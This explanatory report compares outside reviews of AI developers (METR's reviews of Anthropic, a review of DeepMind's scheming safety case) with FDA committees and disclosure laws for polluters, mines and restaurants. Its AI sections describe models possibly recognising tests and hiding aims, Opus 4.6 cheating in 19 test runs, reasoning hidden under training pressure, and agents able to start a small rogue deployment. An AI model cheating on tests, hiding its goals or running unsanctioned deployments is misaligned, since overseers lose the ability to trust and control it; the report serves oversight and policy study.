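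The FDA usually agrees with its advisory committees. *Association Between Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committee Recommendations and Agency Actions* (Zhang, Schwartz and Ross, 2019) found that the FDA departed from 22% of recommendations between 2008 and 2015, and was stricter than the committee in three-quarters of those cases. *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making on Prescription Drugs* (Daval, Teng and colleagues, 2023) covered only drugs, from 2010 to 2021, and found that the FDA's action matched 88% of votes. The agency approved 97% of the drugs that committees supported, but also about a third of those they opposed. Neither study can show how often a vote changed the FDA's decision, since the agency may already have been leaning the same way.

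The best-known disagreement concerned aducanumab, Biogen's drug for Alzheimer's disease. Biogen stopped two large trials in 2019 because they seemed likely to fail, but a later analysis suggested a benefit in one of them. In November 2020 the FDA asked its committee whether that trial could serve as the main evidence that the drug worked. Ten members voted no, one was uncertain and none voted yes. The FDA approved aducanumab anyway the following June, after which three members resigned. The agency's reason was that the drug cleared a protein from the brain, which it considered reasonably likely to help patients, but it had not asked the committee to vote on that argument.

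The FDA and Biogen had written a joint briefing paper for the meeting instead of separate ones, which made it harder to tell the agency's views from the company's. An FDA statistician's dissent still appeared in the published material, so the committee could see that the agency's experts were divided. The vote didn't stop the approval, but it left doctors and insurers with a public record of the objections. Medicare, the government insurer for older Americans, restricted coverage in 2022, and Biogen discontinued the drug in 2024.

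The FDA has been using these committees less. Daval and colleagues counted 50 meetings on drugs in 2012 and 18 in each of 2020 and 2021. According to KFF Health News, George Tidmarsh, then the head of the FDA's drug centre, said in September 2025 that he wanted to move away from meetings on individual drugs. He thought they were redundant because the agency was now publishing its letters rejecting drugs. But unlike a letter explaining a decision already made, a committee can challenge the FDA's reasoning beforehand.

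### METR's first review of Anthropic

No regulator convenes such a committee for AI models, so developers arrange their own reviews. They have most often turned to METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. METR relies on donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, though developers give it free access to their models, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*.

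In August 2025 Anthropic gave METR a draft of its first sabotage risk report. A risk report is a developer's published assessment of the dangers its models pose and the safeguards in place. Sabotage here means actions that a misaligned model takes on its own and that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. Anthropic argued that the risk from Claude Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 was very low, and METR agreed in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025).

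METR received the unredacted report, sample data from the tests, and a draft critique by Anthropic's own stress-testing team. It also asked Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions in writing, including that the model had never been seen underperforming on purpose. METR wanted to check the answers with employees who had not read them. Anthropic asked for volunteers, but METR had interviewed only one by the time it published. That employee's account broadly matched the company's.

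One of the questions exposed a mistake. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers monitor that text for signs of bad intentions. If a developer penalises suspicious reasoning during training, the model may learn to stop writing it down without changing what it does. Anthropic first told METR that it had put a negligible amount of such pressure on the models. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated and found that it might not have been negligible. It rewrote parts of the risk report and proposed ways to reduce the pressure on future models. METR's question led Anthropic to evidence that it had apparently overlooked, and may have affected how the company trains models as well as how it describes them.

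METR also raised fewer objections as Anthropic revised the draft. An earlier version of the review listed six significant issues and 17 minor ones, and the final version listed three and nine. The main remaining disagreement was about how far to trust the tests. METR thought Opus 4 might have learned to recognise a test, or to hide its aims, without ever writing this down. METR still considered significant sabotage unlikely because the model was not very capable.

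A nondisclosure agreement let Anthropic check the review for confidential information before publication, and Anthropic made no changes. METR published the review on 28 October, about five months after Opus 4 went on sale. That was too late to inform the decision to release the model, though the review could still be used to correct Anthropic's account of it.

### The reviews of Claude Opus 4.6

The next review began sooner, but still after the model's release. Anthropic published its sabotage risk report for Claude Opus 4.6 on 10 February 2026, when the model was already on sale, and gave METR the full version a day later. METR asked more than two dozen questions and sent back a draft review on 25 February. Anthropic revised the report by 3 March. This time Anthropic could veto the whole review as well as redact it, but it used neither power to change a major conclusion. METR reworded one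 minor point to reveal less about how Anthropic had trained the model.

METR again agreed in its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) that the overall risk was very low. But it was uncertain about one of the four main claims behind that conclusion, that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals from Anthropic's tests. Many of those tests used artificial scenarios that the model might have recognised. In its own tests, METR had also caught the model cheating in 19 runs, compared with five for the previous version, although it had not checked the two models in quite the same way.

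METR also objected to how Anthropic had judged the model's abilities. Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees and wrote that none of them believed the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, even with better tools. Three had first said that this was likely and two that it was already possible, but all five changed their answers after Anthropic followed up with them. METR pointed out that the follow-up might have pressured them, because Anthropic questioned the people who had given the worrying answer.

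After Anthropic's revisions, METR removed two significant issues and six minor ones from the second version of its review. One of the significant issues was that Anthropic had not clearly stated, in testable terms, what capabilities a model would need to commit sabotage. METR dropped or downgraded some other objections because of private explanations from Anthropic. For instance, it had worried that some training exercises might reward a model for seeking power. Anthropic shared more results from an automated scan of the exercises and said that staff had looked at the 4% on which the scan failed. The public can see that this satisfied METR but can't examine the evidence.

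METR acknowledged that it was confident partly because Opus 4.6 had already been in public use for weeks without a major incident (METR, 2026). Reviewers who report before a release don't have that evidence, so they would need stronger test results to reach the same conclusion, or would have to accept more uncertainty.

In May 2026 METR went further in reviewing another Anthropic document, the February 2026 Risk Report. In the section on automated research and development (R&D), Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its models taking over research. METR (2026) found the evidence inadequate and said it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion on that evidence alone. The evidence again included a small staff survey, in which Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR accepted the conclusion only because later tests and the model's record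 in use suggested that the model could not automate research.

Anthropic proposed changes to that section too. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) took them into account but still found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Neither 2026 review is known to have led Anthropic to restrict or withdraw Opus 4.6, but METR had agreed that the risk was very low, which gave Anthropic no reason to do either. These reviews therefore can't show what a developer would do if a reviewer concluded that a model was dangerous.

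### A report on four developers

Between February and March 2026, METR reviewed companies instead of single models. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let it test their most capable internal models and gave it private information about how they used and monitored those models. METR wanted to know whether AI agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", in which a group of agents runs on its own without human knowledge or permission.

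METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) concluded that the agents could plausibly start a small rogue deployment, but could not make it robust enough to survive serious efforts to stop it. METR expected such deployments to become substantially more robust within months. This conclusion was more worrying than those of METR's earlier reviews. The companies received a draft a week before publication as a courtesy, but had no right to approve the report.

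Each company could also influence what the public learned by withdrawing without explanation before it approved the use of its private information. METR would then not have disclosed that the company had taken part. Readers can't tell whether a fifth company joined and then withdrew, so unlike the sceptical judge in Milgrom and Roberts's model, they can't treat its silence as a bad sign.

Companies could also redact or anonymise private information about themselves. METR mentioned a redaction only where it thought the redaction was highly relevant to its conclusions. It was reluctant to challenge redactions because it depends on good relations with the companies. It says it sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. It also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies.

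Leaving out a weak claim is normal editorial practice, but METR was making these choices about organisations whose cooperation it would need again, and readers can't check whether it would have treated an unfriendly company the same way. Avoiding comparisons also has a drawback, because a customer or regulator who knew which of the four companies had the weakest monitoring could press that company to improve. METR disclosed these limits itself and said future assessments should have clearer standards for what companies must reveal.

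### The review of Google DeepMind's safety case

Six reviewers with backgrounds in engineering safety, AI governance and machine learning examined a Google DeepMind safety case with almost no help from the company. They published their findings in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, April 2026). They report that each of them spent about one day a week on the review for three months, which adds up to four months of full-time work for one person. DeepMind clarified its main claim before they started and had a chance to comment on a draft near the end.

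The safety case concerned "scheming", in which a model secretly pursues aims that its developers did not intend. DeepMind argued that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm in this way. The company reasoned that a model would need both to be as good as the most skilled humans at evading oversight and to understand its own situation, such as how people were monitoring it. DeepMind then used test results to argue that Gemini lacked at least one of these abilities.

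The reviewers tried to show that the system was unsafe, a method borrowed from safety engineering to counter the authors' tendency to look for supporting evidence. They praised DeepMind for publishing an unusually clear argument. But DeepMind had not defined "severe harm", so the reviewers had to define it themselves as losses above $1 billion, at least 100 deaths or thousands of casualties in a single incident. DeepMind also had not specified whether "the model" included tools and long-term memory, or whether "internal deployment" meant a few research teams or all of Google, with its roughly 185,000 employees. A model with access to Search or Android could do far more damage than one that only DeepMind's researchers used.

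Barrett and colleagues also disputed the argument's premise that people under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million within 45 minutes because of a mistake in its software. Neither incident required stealth. Only the CrowdStrike failure clearly meets the reviewers' definition of severe harm, with estimated losses of $2 billion or more in Britain alone. The two incidents show that one change can get past ordinary checks and cause enormous damage, which DeepMind had not ruled out, but because both were accidents, they don't show how often a deliberate saboteur would succeed.

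The reviewers judged that the test results moderately supported the claim that Gemini performed poorly on the tasks DeepMind had designed, but only weakly supported the claim that it lacked the dangerous abilities in real use. DeepMind had not proved that the model was performing as well as it could. The reviewers also wanted evidence about the company's procedures, because aviation and nuclear regulators don't rely on product tests alone.

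Some of these gaps may exist only in what DeepMind published, since the company may have hazard analyses that it did not release. Barrett and colleagues also could not tell whether DeepMind had used the safety case in deciding to deploy Gemini or had written it only as research, and they judged it by the stricter standard for deployment. The reviewers say that with closer contact they could have rejected the case early and asked for the missing documents before spending more time on it. Their independence let them write a much harsher review than METR's, but they could not learn which of their criticisms the company could have answered.

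### Anthropic's rules for outside review

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. Version 3.4, in force since 8 July, requires the company to obtain an outside review when a risk report covers a "highly capable" model and is also "significantly redacted". A report is significantly redacted if the public version leaves out so much that a reader could not meaningfully judge its conclusions.

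A model counts as highly capable if Anthropic concludes that it has crossed the policy's threshold for automated AI research. The threshold is crossed if the model could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if there is a "dramatic acceleration", in which AI capabilities advance at twice their earlier rate, plausibly because of automated research, and seem likely to speed up further. The threshold also governs some commitments that apply only under stated conditions about what competitors are doing.

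Outside review can also begin at the request of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which can choose directors of the company. In April, Anthropic (2026) gave the Trust this power and required that it approve the choice of reviewers. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reported that the Trust had not requested a review of the August 2026 Risk Report. Anthropic selects the reviewers after consulting its board. They must have relevant expertise and reasons to be candid, and neither they nor their managers may have a financial interest in Anthropic or close personal relationships with its staff.

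Reviewers receive the report within a week of the board and the Trust, and Anthropic asks them to publish their comments within 30 days. By that point, the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy have already approved the report and decided on any development or release plans that depend on it. Anthropic says it will work toward finishing outside reviews before the board's review, and may later require this. Reviewers must not disclose confidential information but can otherwise publish what they like, including complaints about how Anthropic treated them. The outside review rules don't require Anthropic to answer reviewers' objections.

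Anthropic said in August that its models had not reached the acceleration threshold, but METR questioned that conclusion after spending about 11 weeks examining the company's internal data and interviewing employees. METR estimated that by October Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI was responsible for most of the increase. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra of METR thought the threshold for dramatic acceleration had been crossed, according to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

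Anthropic's redactions made this hard for outsiders to judge. 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* explains that METR could disclose that redactions existed and whether they mattered, but that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most convincing about the role of AI. Anthropic's policy would make outside review compulsory in this situation, but only if Anthropic agreed that it had crossed the threshold. Anthropic had given METR access voluntarily, and allowed it to publish its disagreement in the month when Anthropic planned to sell shares to the public.

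### Evaluators inside the company

In October 2026 Anthropic greatly expanded METR's access, giving six METR employees company laptops, office space and access to internal tools broadly comparable to what Anthropic's own risk assessors have, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. METR can publish its findings about risks, incidents and safety practices without prior approval. Anthropic can remove a few kinds of information, such as customer data and details of model architecture, but METR can say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified.

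Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help attackers or competitors, so it wants evaluators to see the evidence and report their conclusions. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, does narrower reviews than METR and needs permission to publish the results. OpenAI has promised a system of embedded evaluators similar to Anthropic's.

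The new terms did not apply to every review at once. METR released *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) on 20 October, five days after the announcement, but had agreed to the work under the old terms. The reviewers worked only from the company's internal report, and Anthropic could still veto publication.

Before the details were public, Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it was not, because METR had too few staff and Anthropic could take back any authority METR had. METR had disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges wrote that an accountant with such ties might have to withdraw from an audit. The October terms answer part of this criticism, because Anthropic gave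 up its right to block publication. But METR is still there by invitation, and working beside Anthropic's staff every day may strengthen the social ties.

| Review | Access to private evidence | Who chooses reviewers | Timing | Control over publication | Power over the product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FDA advisory committee | FDA staff analyse the full trial data | FDA | Before approval | FDA publishes papers and votes | FDA can refuse approval, whatever the vote |
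| METR on Opus 4.6, March 2026 | Full report and answers to questions | Anthropic | After release | Anthropic could veto or redact | None |
| METR on four developers | Internal models and private data | Companies could join or leave | During internal use | Companies could redact but not veto | None |
| Six reviewers on Gemini 2.5 Pro | Almost none | Themselves | After release | Reviewers | None |
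| Anthropic's policy, version 3.4 | Almost unredacted report | Anthropic, with the Trust's approval | After executives decide | Reviewers, apart from confidential facts | None |
| METR team inside Anthropic | Close to that of employees | Anthropic | Continuous | METR, apart from limited redactions | None |

AI reviewers have mostly had to give up some independence to get more access. The DeepMind reviewers had no obligations to the company but saw almost none of its private information, while METR saw far more but had to protect its relationship with each company. The FDA avoids this trade-off because a drug company that withholds its data can't sell the drug. An AI developer can refuse a reviewer and still release its model, unless a law or contract prevents it.

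The FDA, rather than the company, also decides whether to follow the committee's advice. It can reject that advice, as it did with aducanumab, but it doesn't profit from the drug. Anthropic has a commercial interest in the outcome when it weighs METR's advice against its own judgement.

### Should audits be mandatory?

Voluntary reviews cover only companies that agree to them, and a company with something to hide has the most reason to refuse. The reviews of Anthropic also suggest that even a willing developer makes mistakes that favour its own case. Anthropic underestimated the pressure it had put on its models' reasoning, and counted a missing survey answer as reassuring. An audit is an independent check of a company's claims and practices against a standard. If the law required audits, a regulator could set their scope and stop a company from withdrawing when the findings looked bad.

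In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest models to hire an independent auditor every year from 2026, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage and colleagues, 2026) proposes four levels of assurance, from a short audit of one system to continuous checks that could withstand deliberate deception by the company. Anthropic recommends in its policy that third parties decide which developers must make a case for safety and whether the case is good enough. In the voluntary White House accord of September 2026, six companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators.

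Compulsory audits can still be dishonest. In the Indian state of Gujarat, many factories had to hire auditors to measure their pollution, and the auditors often reported false readings just below the legal limit. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment in which some factories were assigned auditors at random. A central fund paid these auditors, and other inspectors rechecked some of their readings. The randomly assigned auditors were about 80% less likely to falsely report a factory as compliant, and the factories then reduced their pollution. Rechecking might work less well for AI, because a judgement about whether a model is hiding its goals is harder to repeat than a pollution reading, but a regulator could still copy the random assignment and central payment.

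Audits take time that developers may not want to give. The DeepMind review covered one round of criticism of one document and lasted three months, longer than GPT-6 Astra remained OpenAI's leading model. Auditing the company every few months would fit the pace of model releases better than auditing each model, and METR designed its report on four developers to be repeated this way. An auditor would then have to rely on the company to report important changes between audits, or keep its own staff at the company.

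Deep access also creates security risks. An auditor that works with several developers holds secrets from all of them, which makes it a target for spies and criminals. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026. Attackers stole a key for using public models and later probed METR's public systems. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive.

The shortage of qualified people may be the hardest problem. Anthropic acknowledges that no well-established organisations or procedures exist for this kind of review. Auditors need to understand how a model might mislead its testers, and people with that skill can usually earn more at the companies they would audit. Rules against financial and personal ties exclude some of those who remain. Money can help, and METR raised commitments of about $71 million in six months of 2026, but new staff need time to learn the work. Developers that sign the European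 Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in 2025, agree to use independent evaluators for models with systemic risk, but they can go without if they search early and find nobody qualified.

If a law required full audits before enough auditors existed, companies might hire inexperienced or lenient auditors and present their approval as proof of safety. A regulator could begin with questions that ordinary auditors can answer, such as whether a developer ran the tests it listed, reported survey answers correctly and monitored as much of its models' activity as it claimed. Anthropic's policy already provides for a roughly annual outside check of whether the company followed its own procedures. Leaving such checks to ordinary auditors could let the few groups able to judge whether a model could deceive its testers concentrate on that work.

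## How disclosure duties change what companies do

A disclosure duty needs fewer experts than an audit because it relies on other people to react to what a company reports. Governments have imposed such duties on polluters, mine owners and restaurants, and economists have measured what happened afterwards. Conduct often improved, or at least appeared to. But a company may also avoid looking for problems if it must report whatever it finds.

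### Who reacts

Disclosure can lead buyers to go elsewhere. *Digitizing Disclosure*, a study run with the review site Yelp and the city of San Francisco, found that posting hygiene scores on Yelp cut people's intentions to buy from low-scoring restaurants by 12% compared with higher-scoring ones. A warning shown only for the worst restaurants cut purchase intentions by a further 9%, and restaurants that had received a warning were less likely to receive another.

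Disclosure can change what a company does even when its customers can't switch to a competitor. Since the late 1990s, American water suppliers have had to send customers a yearly report on contaminants and rule violations, although most households have only one supplier. *The impacts of the "right to know"* examined 517 water systems in Massachusetts from 1990 to 2003. Larger utilities, which had to mail the report to every customer, reduced their violations by 30% to 44%. Customers may have complained to local officials, or managers may have disliked mailing out bad news about their own utilities.

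When a company discloses harm, investors may sell its shares because they expect fines and lawsuits, or because they don't want to profit from the harm. Neighbours can campaign against a factory, and regulators can use its reports to decide where to inspect. Employees can demand changes or resign, which should matter to AI developers because experienced researchers are scarce.

Managers sometimes react before anyone else does, because a reporting duty forces them to add up figures they had never seen in one place. In June 1988, just before American factories had to file their first reports on toxic pollution, the chemical company Monsanto promised to cut its toxic air emissions by 90% within about four years.

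### Toxic releases and share prices

Those reports went into the Toxics Release Inventory, which Congress created in 1986, two years after a gas leak from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Manufacturers had to report their releases in a standard form for each chemical at each factory, according to Brookings' *Is Sunshine the Best Disinfectant*. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) published the first figures in June 1989.

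*Pollution as News* (Hamilton, 1995) tested whether the pollution figures gave journalists and investors new information. Journalists were more likely to write about a company's pollution if it had reported higher figures. On the day the figures came out, the reporting companies lost an average of $4.1 million in market value, relative to what movements in the wider market would have predicted. The loss was small for a large manufacturer, but it suggests that investors had not already known how much these companies polluted.

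Konar and Cohen (1997) found in *Information As Regulation* that the companies whose shares fell most on the day their emissions data were published later reduced their emissions more than others in the same industry. This doesn't prove that the fall in share price caused the reductions. The same companies may have been under more pressure from newspapers and regulators, or may have had more pollution that was cheap to cut.

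Nationally, reported releases fell by 46% between 1988 and 1999, according to Brookings. It is hard to tell how much of this the inventory caused, because nobody had collected comparable figures before it began and releases may already have been falling. Bui's *Public Disclosure of Private Information as a Tool for Regulating Environmental Emissions* raised this problem for oil refineries, whose reported releases fell by more than 45% between 1988 and 1994. Congress tightened the Clean Air Act in 1990, and a refinery that installs equipment to meet one pollution rule may reduce other releases too. Factories could also estimate their releases instead of measuring them, so some of the reported decline may have come from changes in how they made those estimates.

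The two share-price studies still show that journalists and investors noticed the figures, and that the companies whose share prices fell most later reported the largest cuts. They don't show how much of the national decline would have happened without publication.

### Mine safety records in financial reports

Mining offers a better test, because a disclosure rule applied to some mines and not to others. In April 2010 an explosion at the Upper Big Branch coal mine in West Virginia killed 29 miners. Congress responded with a section of the Dodd-Frank Act that required mine owners registered with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to list serious safety citations in their regular financial reports. If an inspector found an imminent danger, most of these owners also had to announce it within four business days.

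The mine safety regulator had been publishing these records on its website since 2000, so the law mainly changed who was likely to see them. *The Real Effects of Mandatory Dissemination of Non-Financial Information through Financial Reports* (Christensen, Floyd and colleagues, 2016) compared mines owned by the 151 affected companies with mines whose owners were not registered. After the law took effect, citations per hour of inspection fell by 11% and injuries fell by 13% at the affected mines relative to the others. Labour productivity in the affected coal mines also declined, which raised labour costs by about 0.9% of revenue. This decline makes it more likely that the mines changed how they worked, since better paperwork alone would not have slowed production so much.

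Investors seem to have played a part. When a company announced an imminent danger, its shares fell 0.41% on average. Mutual funds also reduced their holdings, especially funds that advertised socially responsible investment.

Registered companies might have improved after the disaster even without the law, because they are better known and one of them owned Upper Big Branch. Christensen and colleagues found no significant difference between the two groups' trends in the ten years before the law. The groups also responded similarly to a 2006 safety law that followed earlier disasters and covered every mine. These checks can't rule out pressure specific to 2010, but they make the disclosure rule the most likely explanation.

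AI developers already publish many test results in long technical documents that few investors read. If the mining result carries over, including some of those figures in financial reports could change how developers act, even though the information is already public. This would depend on investors understanding the figures, and a count of injured miners is much easier to interpret than a rate of misbehaviour in a simulation.

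### Restaurant grades

In November 1997, a Los Angeles television station broadcast hidden-camera footage of dirty restaurant kitchens. Within two months, the county began giving restaurants hygiene grade cards. Restaurants in most of the county soon had to display them in their windows.

Jin and Leslie, in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (2003), estimated that hygiene grade cards in Los Angeles restaurants raised inspection scores by about 5%. Before the cards were introduced, a restaurant's revenue didn't respond to its hygiene score. Afterwards, restaurants with an A earned about 5% more than they would have with a B. But inspectors might have become more generous once a bad grade could drive customers away, so Jin and Leslie also examined hospital admissions for food-related illness, which fell by about 20% in Los Angeles compared with the rest of California.

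This became one of the best-known results in the study of disclosure. Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader examined public debates over whether to adopt restaurant grading and found that officials and commentators had cited the fall in illness in 61% of them. The researchers were planning a trial of grading in and around Seattle and wanted to know how large an effect to expect.

Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019), in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, concluded that the fall in illness could not be credited to Los Angeles's restaurant grade cards. They extended the hospital data from five years to 26 and found that a large salmonella outbreak in southern California had peaked around 1994, so admissions in Los Angeles were already falling when the cards were introduced. The original method also showed almost the same apparent effect in nearby counties that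 had not changed their grading. When the researchers compared Los Angeles with those counties and corrected a flaw in the statistical model, the effect disappeared.

Jin and Leslie (2019) replied that admissions had fallen in Los Angeles compared with central and northern California. They acknowledged that the difference from the rest of southern California was not significant, and suggested that the cards might have improved hygiene in neighbouring counties too. Ho and colleagues had tested for such spillovers and found no significant ones. The outbreak is the simpler explanation, because it also accounts for the decline before 1998.

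Ho and colleagues did not re-examine inspection scores or revenue, so there is still evidence that scores rose and that customers paid attention to the cards. But Jin and Leslie relied on the hospital data to show that kitchens became cleaner. Without that data, the higher scores could partly reflect lenient inspectors. The Transparency Policy Project cites research by Ho that found grade inflation in San Diego and inconsistent scoring in New York. An AI developer whose sales depended on a published safety score would have a similar reason to raise the score in the easiest way, such as by training its model on tasks that resemble the test.

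### Why a company might stop testing

The figures in these studies came from inspectors, or from factories that were required to report. An AI developer has far more control over whether a bad result exists. Matthews and Postlewaite (1985), in *Quality Testing and Disclosure*, reached the paradoxical conclusion that a seller with this control will leave its product untested only if the law requires it to disclose test results.

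Suppose testing is free and buyers know it. Without a disclosure duty, a seller loses nothing by testing in private, so buyers treat silence as a bad result, as Milgrom and Roberts's sceptical judge does, and the seller has to test and publish. With a disclosure duty, the seller would have to publish any result it had, so buyers take silence to mean that it hasn't tested and treat its product as average. The seller can then avoid the risk of a bad result by not testing.

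In *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, Polinsky and Shavell (2010) made the problem more realistic by assuming that testing costs some companies more than others and that buyers can't see who has tested. As a simplified example, suppose 100 companies each have a product that is equally likely to be safe or dangerous. A product earns $10 million if buyers know it is safe and $2 million if they know it is dangerous. If they don't know, its earnings rise in proportion to the chance that it is safe, so a product with even odds earns $6 million. Testing costs half the companies $1 million each and the other half $4 million each.

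If the law requires companies to disclose any result they have, a company that tests will earn either $10 million or $2 million. The average is $6 million, which it could have earned without testing. Since the test also costs money, no company runs it.

If disclosure is voluntary, the 50 companies with cheap tests run them. About 25 get good results and publish them. The other 25 get bad results and stay silent, as do the 50 that never tested. Only a third of the 75 silent companies have safe products, so buyers are cautious and each company earns only about $4.7 million. Testing therefore gives a company an even chance of gaining about $5.3 million, and a bad result loses it nothing, because it can stay silent. That makes a test worth about $2.7 million, which is more than the cheap test costs but less than the expensive one.

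| Rule | Companies that test | Products whose safety the public learns |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure is voluntary | 50 | 25, all of them safe |
| Companies must disclose any result they have | 0 | 0 |
| Companies must test and disclose | 100 | 100 |

Voluntary disclosure produces more information in this example, but it leaves 25 companies knowingly selling dangerous products. Polinsky and Shavell found that either voluntary or mandatory disclosure can be better for society. In their fuller model, a disclosure duty reduces testing but doesn't end it, because a company can still benefit from a test by adjusting its price to the result.

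The example also assumes that a company can't fix a dangerous product. If a repair cost $3 million, a company with a cheap test and a disclosure duty would expect to earn $7.5 million by testing and making any needed repair, compared with $6 million if it did nothing. The incentive to avoid testing is therefore strongest for problems that are expensive to fix. OpenAI could adjust GPT-6.2 Astra's refusals before release. A developer that suspected its model of hiding its aims might have no comparable fix, and would then have more reason not to investigate.

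A duty to test removes the excuse of not knowing. In the example, it reveals the safety of all 100 products, but the tests cost $250 million, so the duty makes most sense when the danger is serious. Polinsky and Shavell agree that mandatory disclosure would be better if a government could perfectly control what companies investigate, but they say regulators know too little to do this. For example, American bicycle makers must test their brakes for a rider weighing 150 pounds but not for heavier riders, and mattress makers must test whether a mattress resists a flame but not whether its smoke is poisonous. A list of required AI tests could leave similar gaps, and would go out of date faster.

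Another approach is to make companies pay for the harm they cause. Under strict liability, a company must compensate victims even if it was careful, so it has a reason to learn about its product's risks whether or not it must disclose them. In Polinsky and Shavell's model, buyers then don't need the information, because they expect full compensation. But no AI company could compensate the victims of a large enough catastrophe. In the same model, a disclosure duty still discourages companies from investigating risks under a negligence rule, where a company pays only if it was careless.

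Heavier penalties for hiding results can also reduce disclosure. Dye (2017), in *Optimal disclosure decisions when there are penalties for nondisclosure*, modelled a seller that owes buyers damages for withholding what it knew about an asset's value. As the damages rise, the seller discloses less often. Buyers who expect compensation will pay more for an asset whose seller has said nothing, which makes silence more profitable. A fine paid to the government wouldn't protect buyers in this way.

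### The chemical studies that companies kept

Section 8(e) of the US Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 requires companies to inform the EPA immediately if they obtain information that "reasonably supports the conclusion" that a chemical presents a substantial risk. It doesn't require them to test chemicals or otherwise look for such information.

The EPA had separate powers to require tests but rarely used them. In 1991 the GAO, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported that the EPA had received health and environmental test results on only 22 chemicals since 1976 and had assessed 13 of them. In 2005 the GAO found that the law still generally left the EPA to obtain data on chemicals already in use, which was costly. Even without section 8(e), chemical companies might have avoided expensive tests that nobody required, so these findings don't show that the section discouraged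 testing.

Companies had also run many tests without reporting the results. According to the EPA's *Registration and Agreement for TSCA Section 8(e) Compliance Audit Program* (1991), one reason was that some companies had found serious effects, such as tumours in laboratory animals, but weighed them against other evidence and decided that the overall risk was not substantial. The EPA wanted to see the findings first and weigh them itself.

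Companies also had a reason not to report old studies. The law allowed penalties of up to $25,000 a day, so withholding a study for a year could in theory have cost more than $9 million. The EPA therefore made a one-time offer to companies that searched their files and submitted what they should have reported. They would pay $15,000 for each study involving effects in humans and $6,000 for any other, up to a total of $1 million. A company with only $6,000 studies would reach that limit after about 167 of them and could submit the rest at no charge.

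Companies handed over more than 10,000 studies in the audit. The EPA Alumni Association's *Toxic Substances* counts a little over 20,000 reports of substantial risk since 1977, so the audit may have produced a large share of all section 8(e) reports. The economic models assume that companies obey a disclosure duty and respond by testing less. Many chemical companies had instead tested their products and failed to disclose the results, because they misread the duty or didn't expect the EPA to catch them. Lower penalties and an obligation to search their files led them to submit the studies.

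The EPA has also used smaller audits of this kind. When it accused Hewlett-Packard in 1998 of breaking several chemical rules, the company agreed to audit its other sites, with further penalties capped at $600,000. *TSCA Enforcement Environmental Results* records that the audit found enough violations for Hewlett-Packard to pay the full amount.

Some evidence remained undisclosed after the 1991 programme. DuPont used the chemical PFOA to make Teflon at a plant in West Virginia. In 1981 the company found evidence that PFOA could pass from a pregnant worker to her fetus, and by 1991 it had found the chemical in local drinking water at levels above its own guideline. The EPA learned of this only in 2001, when Robert Bilott, a lawyer representing a farmer whose cattle had died, sent the agency documents obtained through a lawsuit. The EPA accused DuPont of breaking section 8(e) and other rules.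 In December 2005 DuPont agreed to pay a $10.25 million penalty and spend $6.25 million on environmental projects, without admitting liability.

This was the largest civil administrative penalty the EPA had ever obtained, but DuPont's sales that year were more than $25 billion. A penalty of that size, imposed more than twenty years after the first finding, gives a company little reason to report a problem with a profitable product. DuPont had also tested its workers' blood and the local water, which the economic models would count as socially useful. If it had not run those tests, it would have had nothing to report under section 8(e), and Bilott would have had fewer documents to find.

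### Research on children at Meta

A company can face much the same incentive without a disclosure law if it expects leaks or lawsuits to make its research public. In 2021 Frances Haugen, a former Facebook employee, gave journalists and Congress internal documents that included research on how Instagram affected teenagers. The company, now called Meta, faced hearings and many lawsuits.

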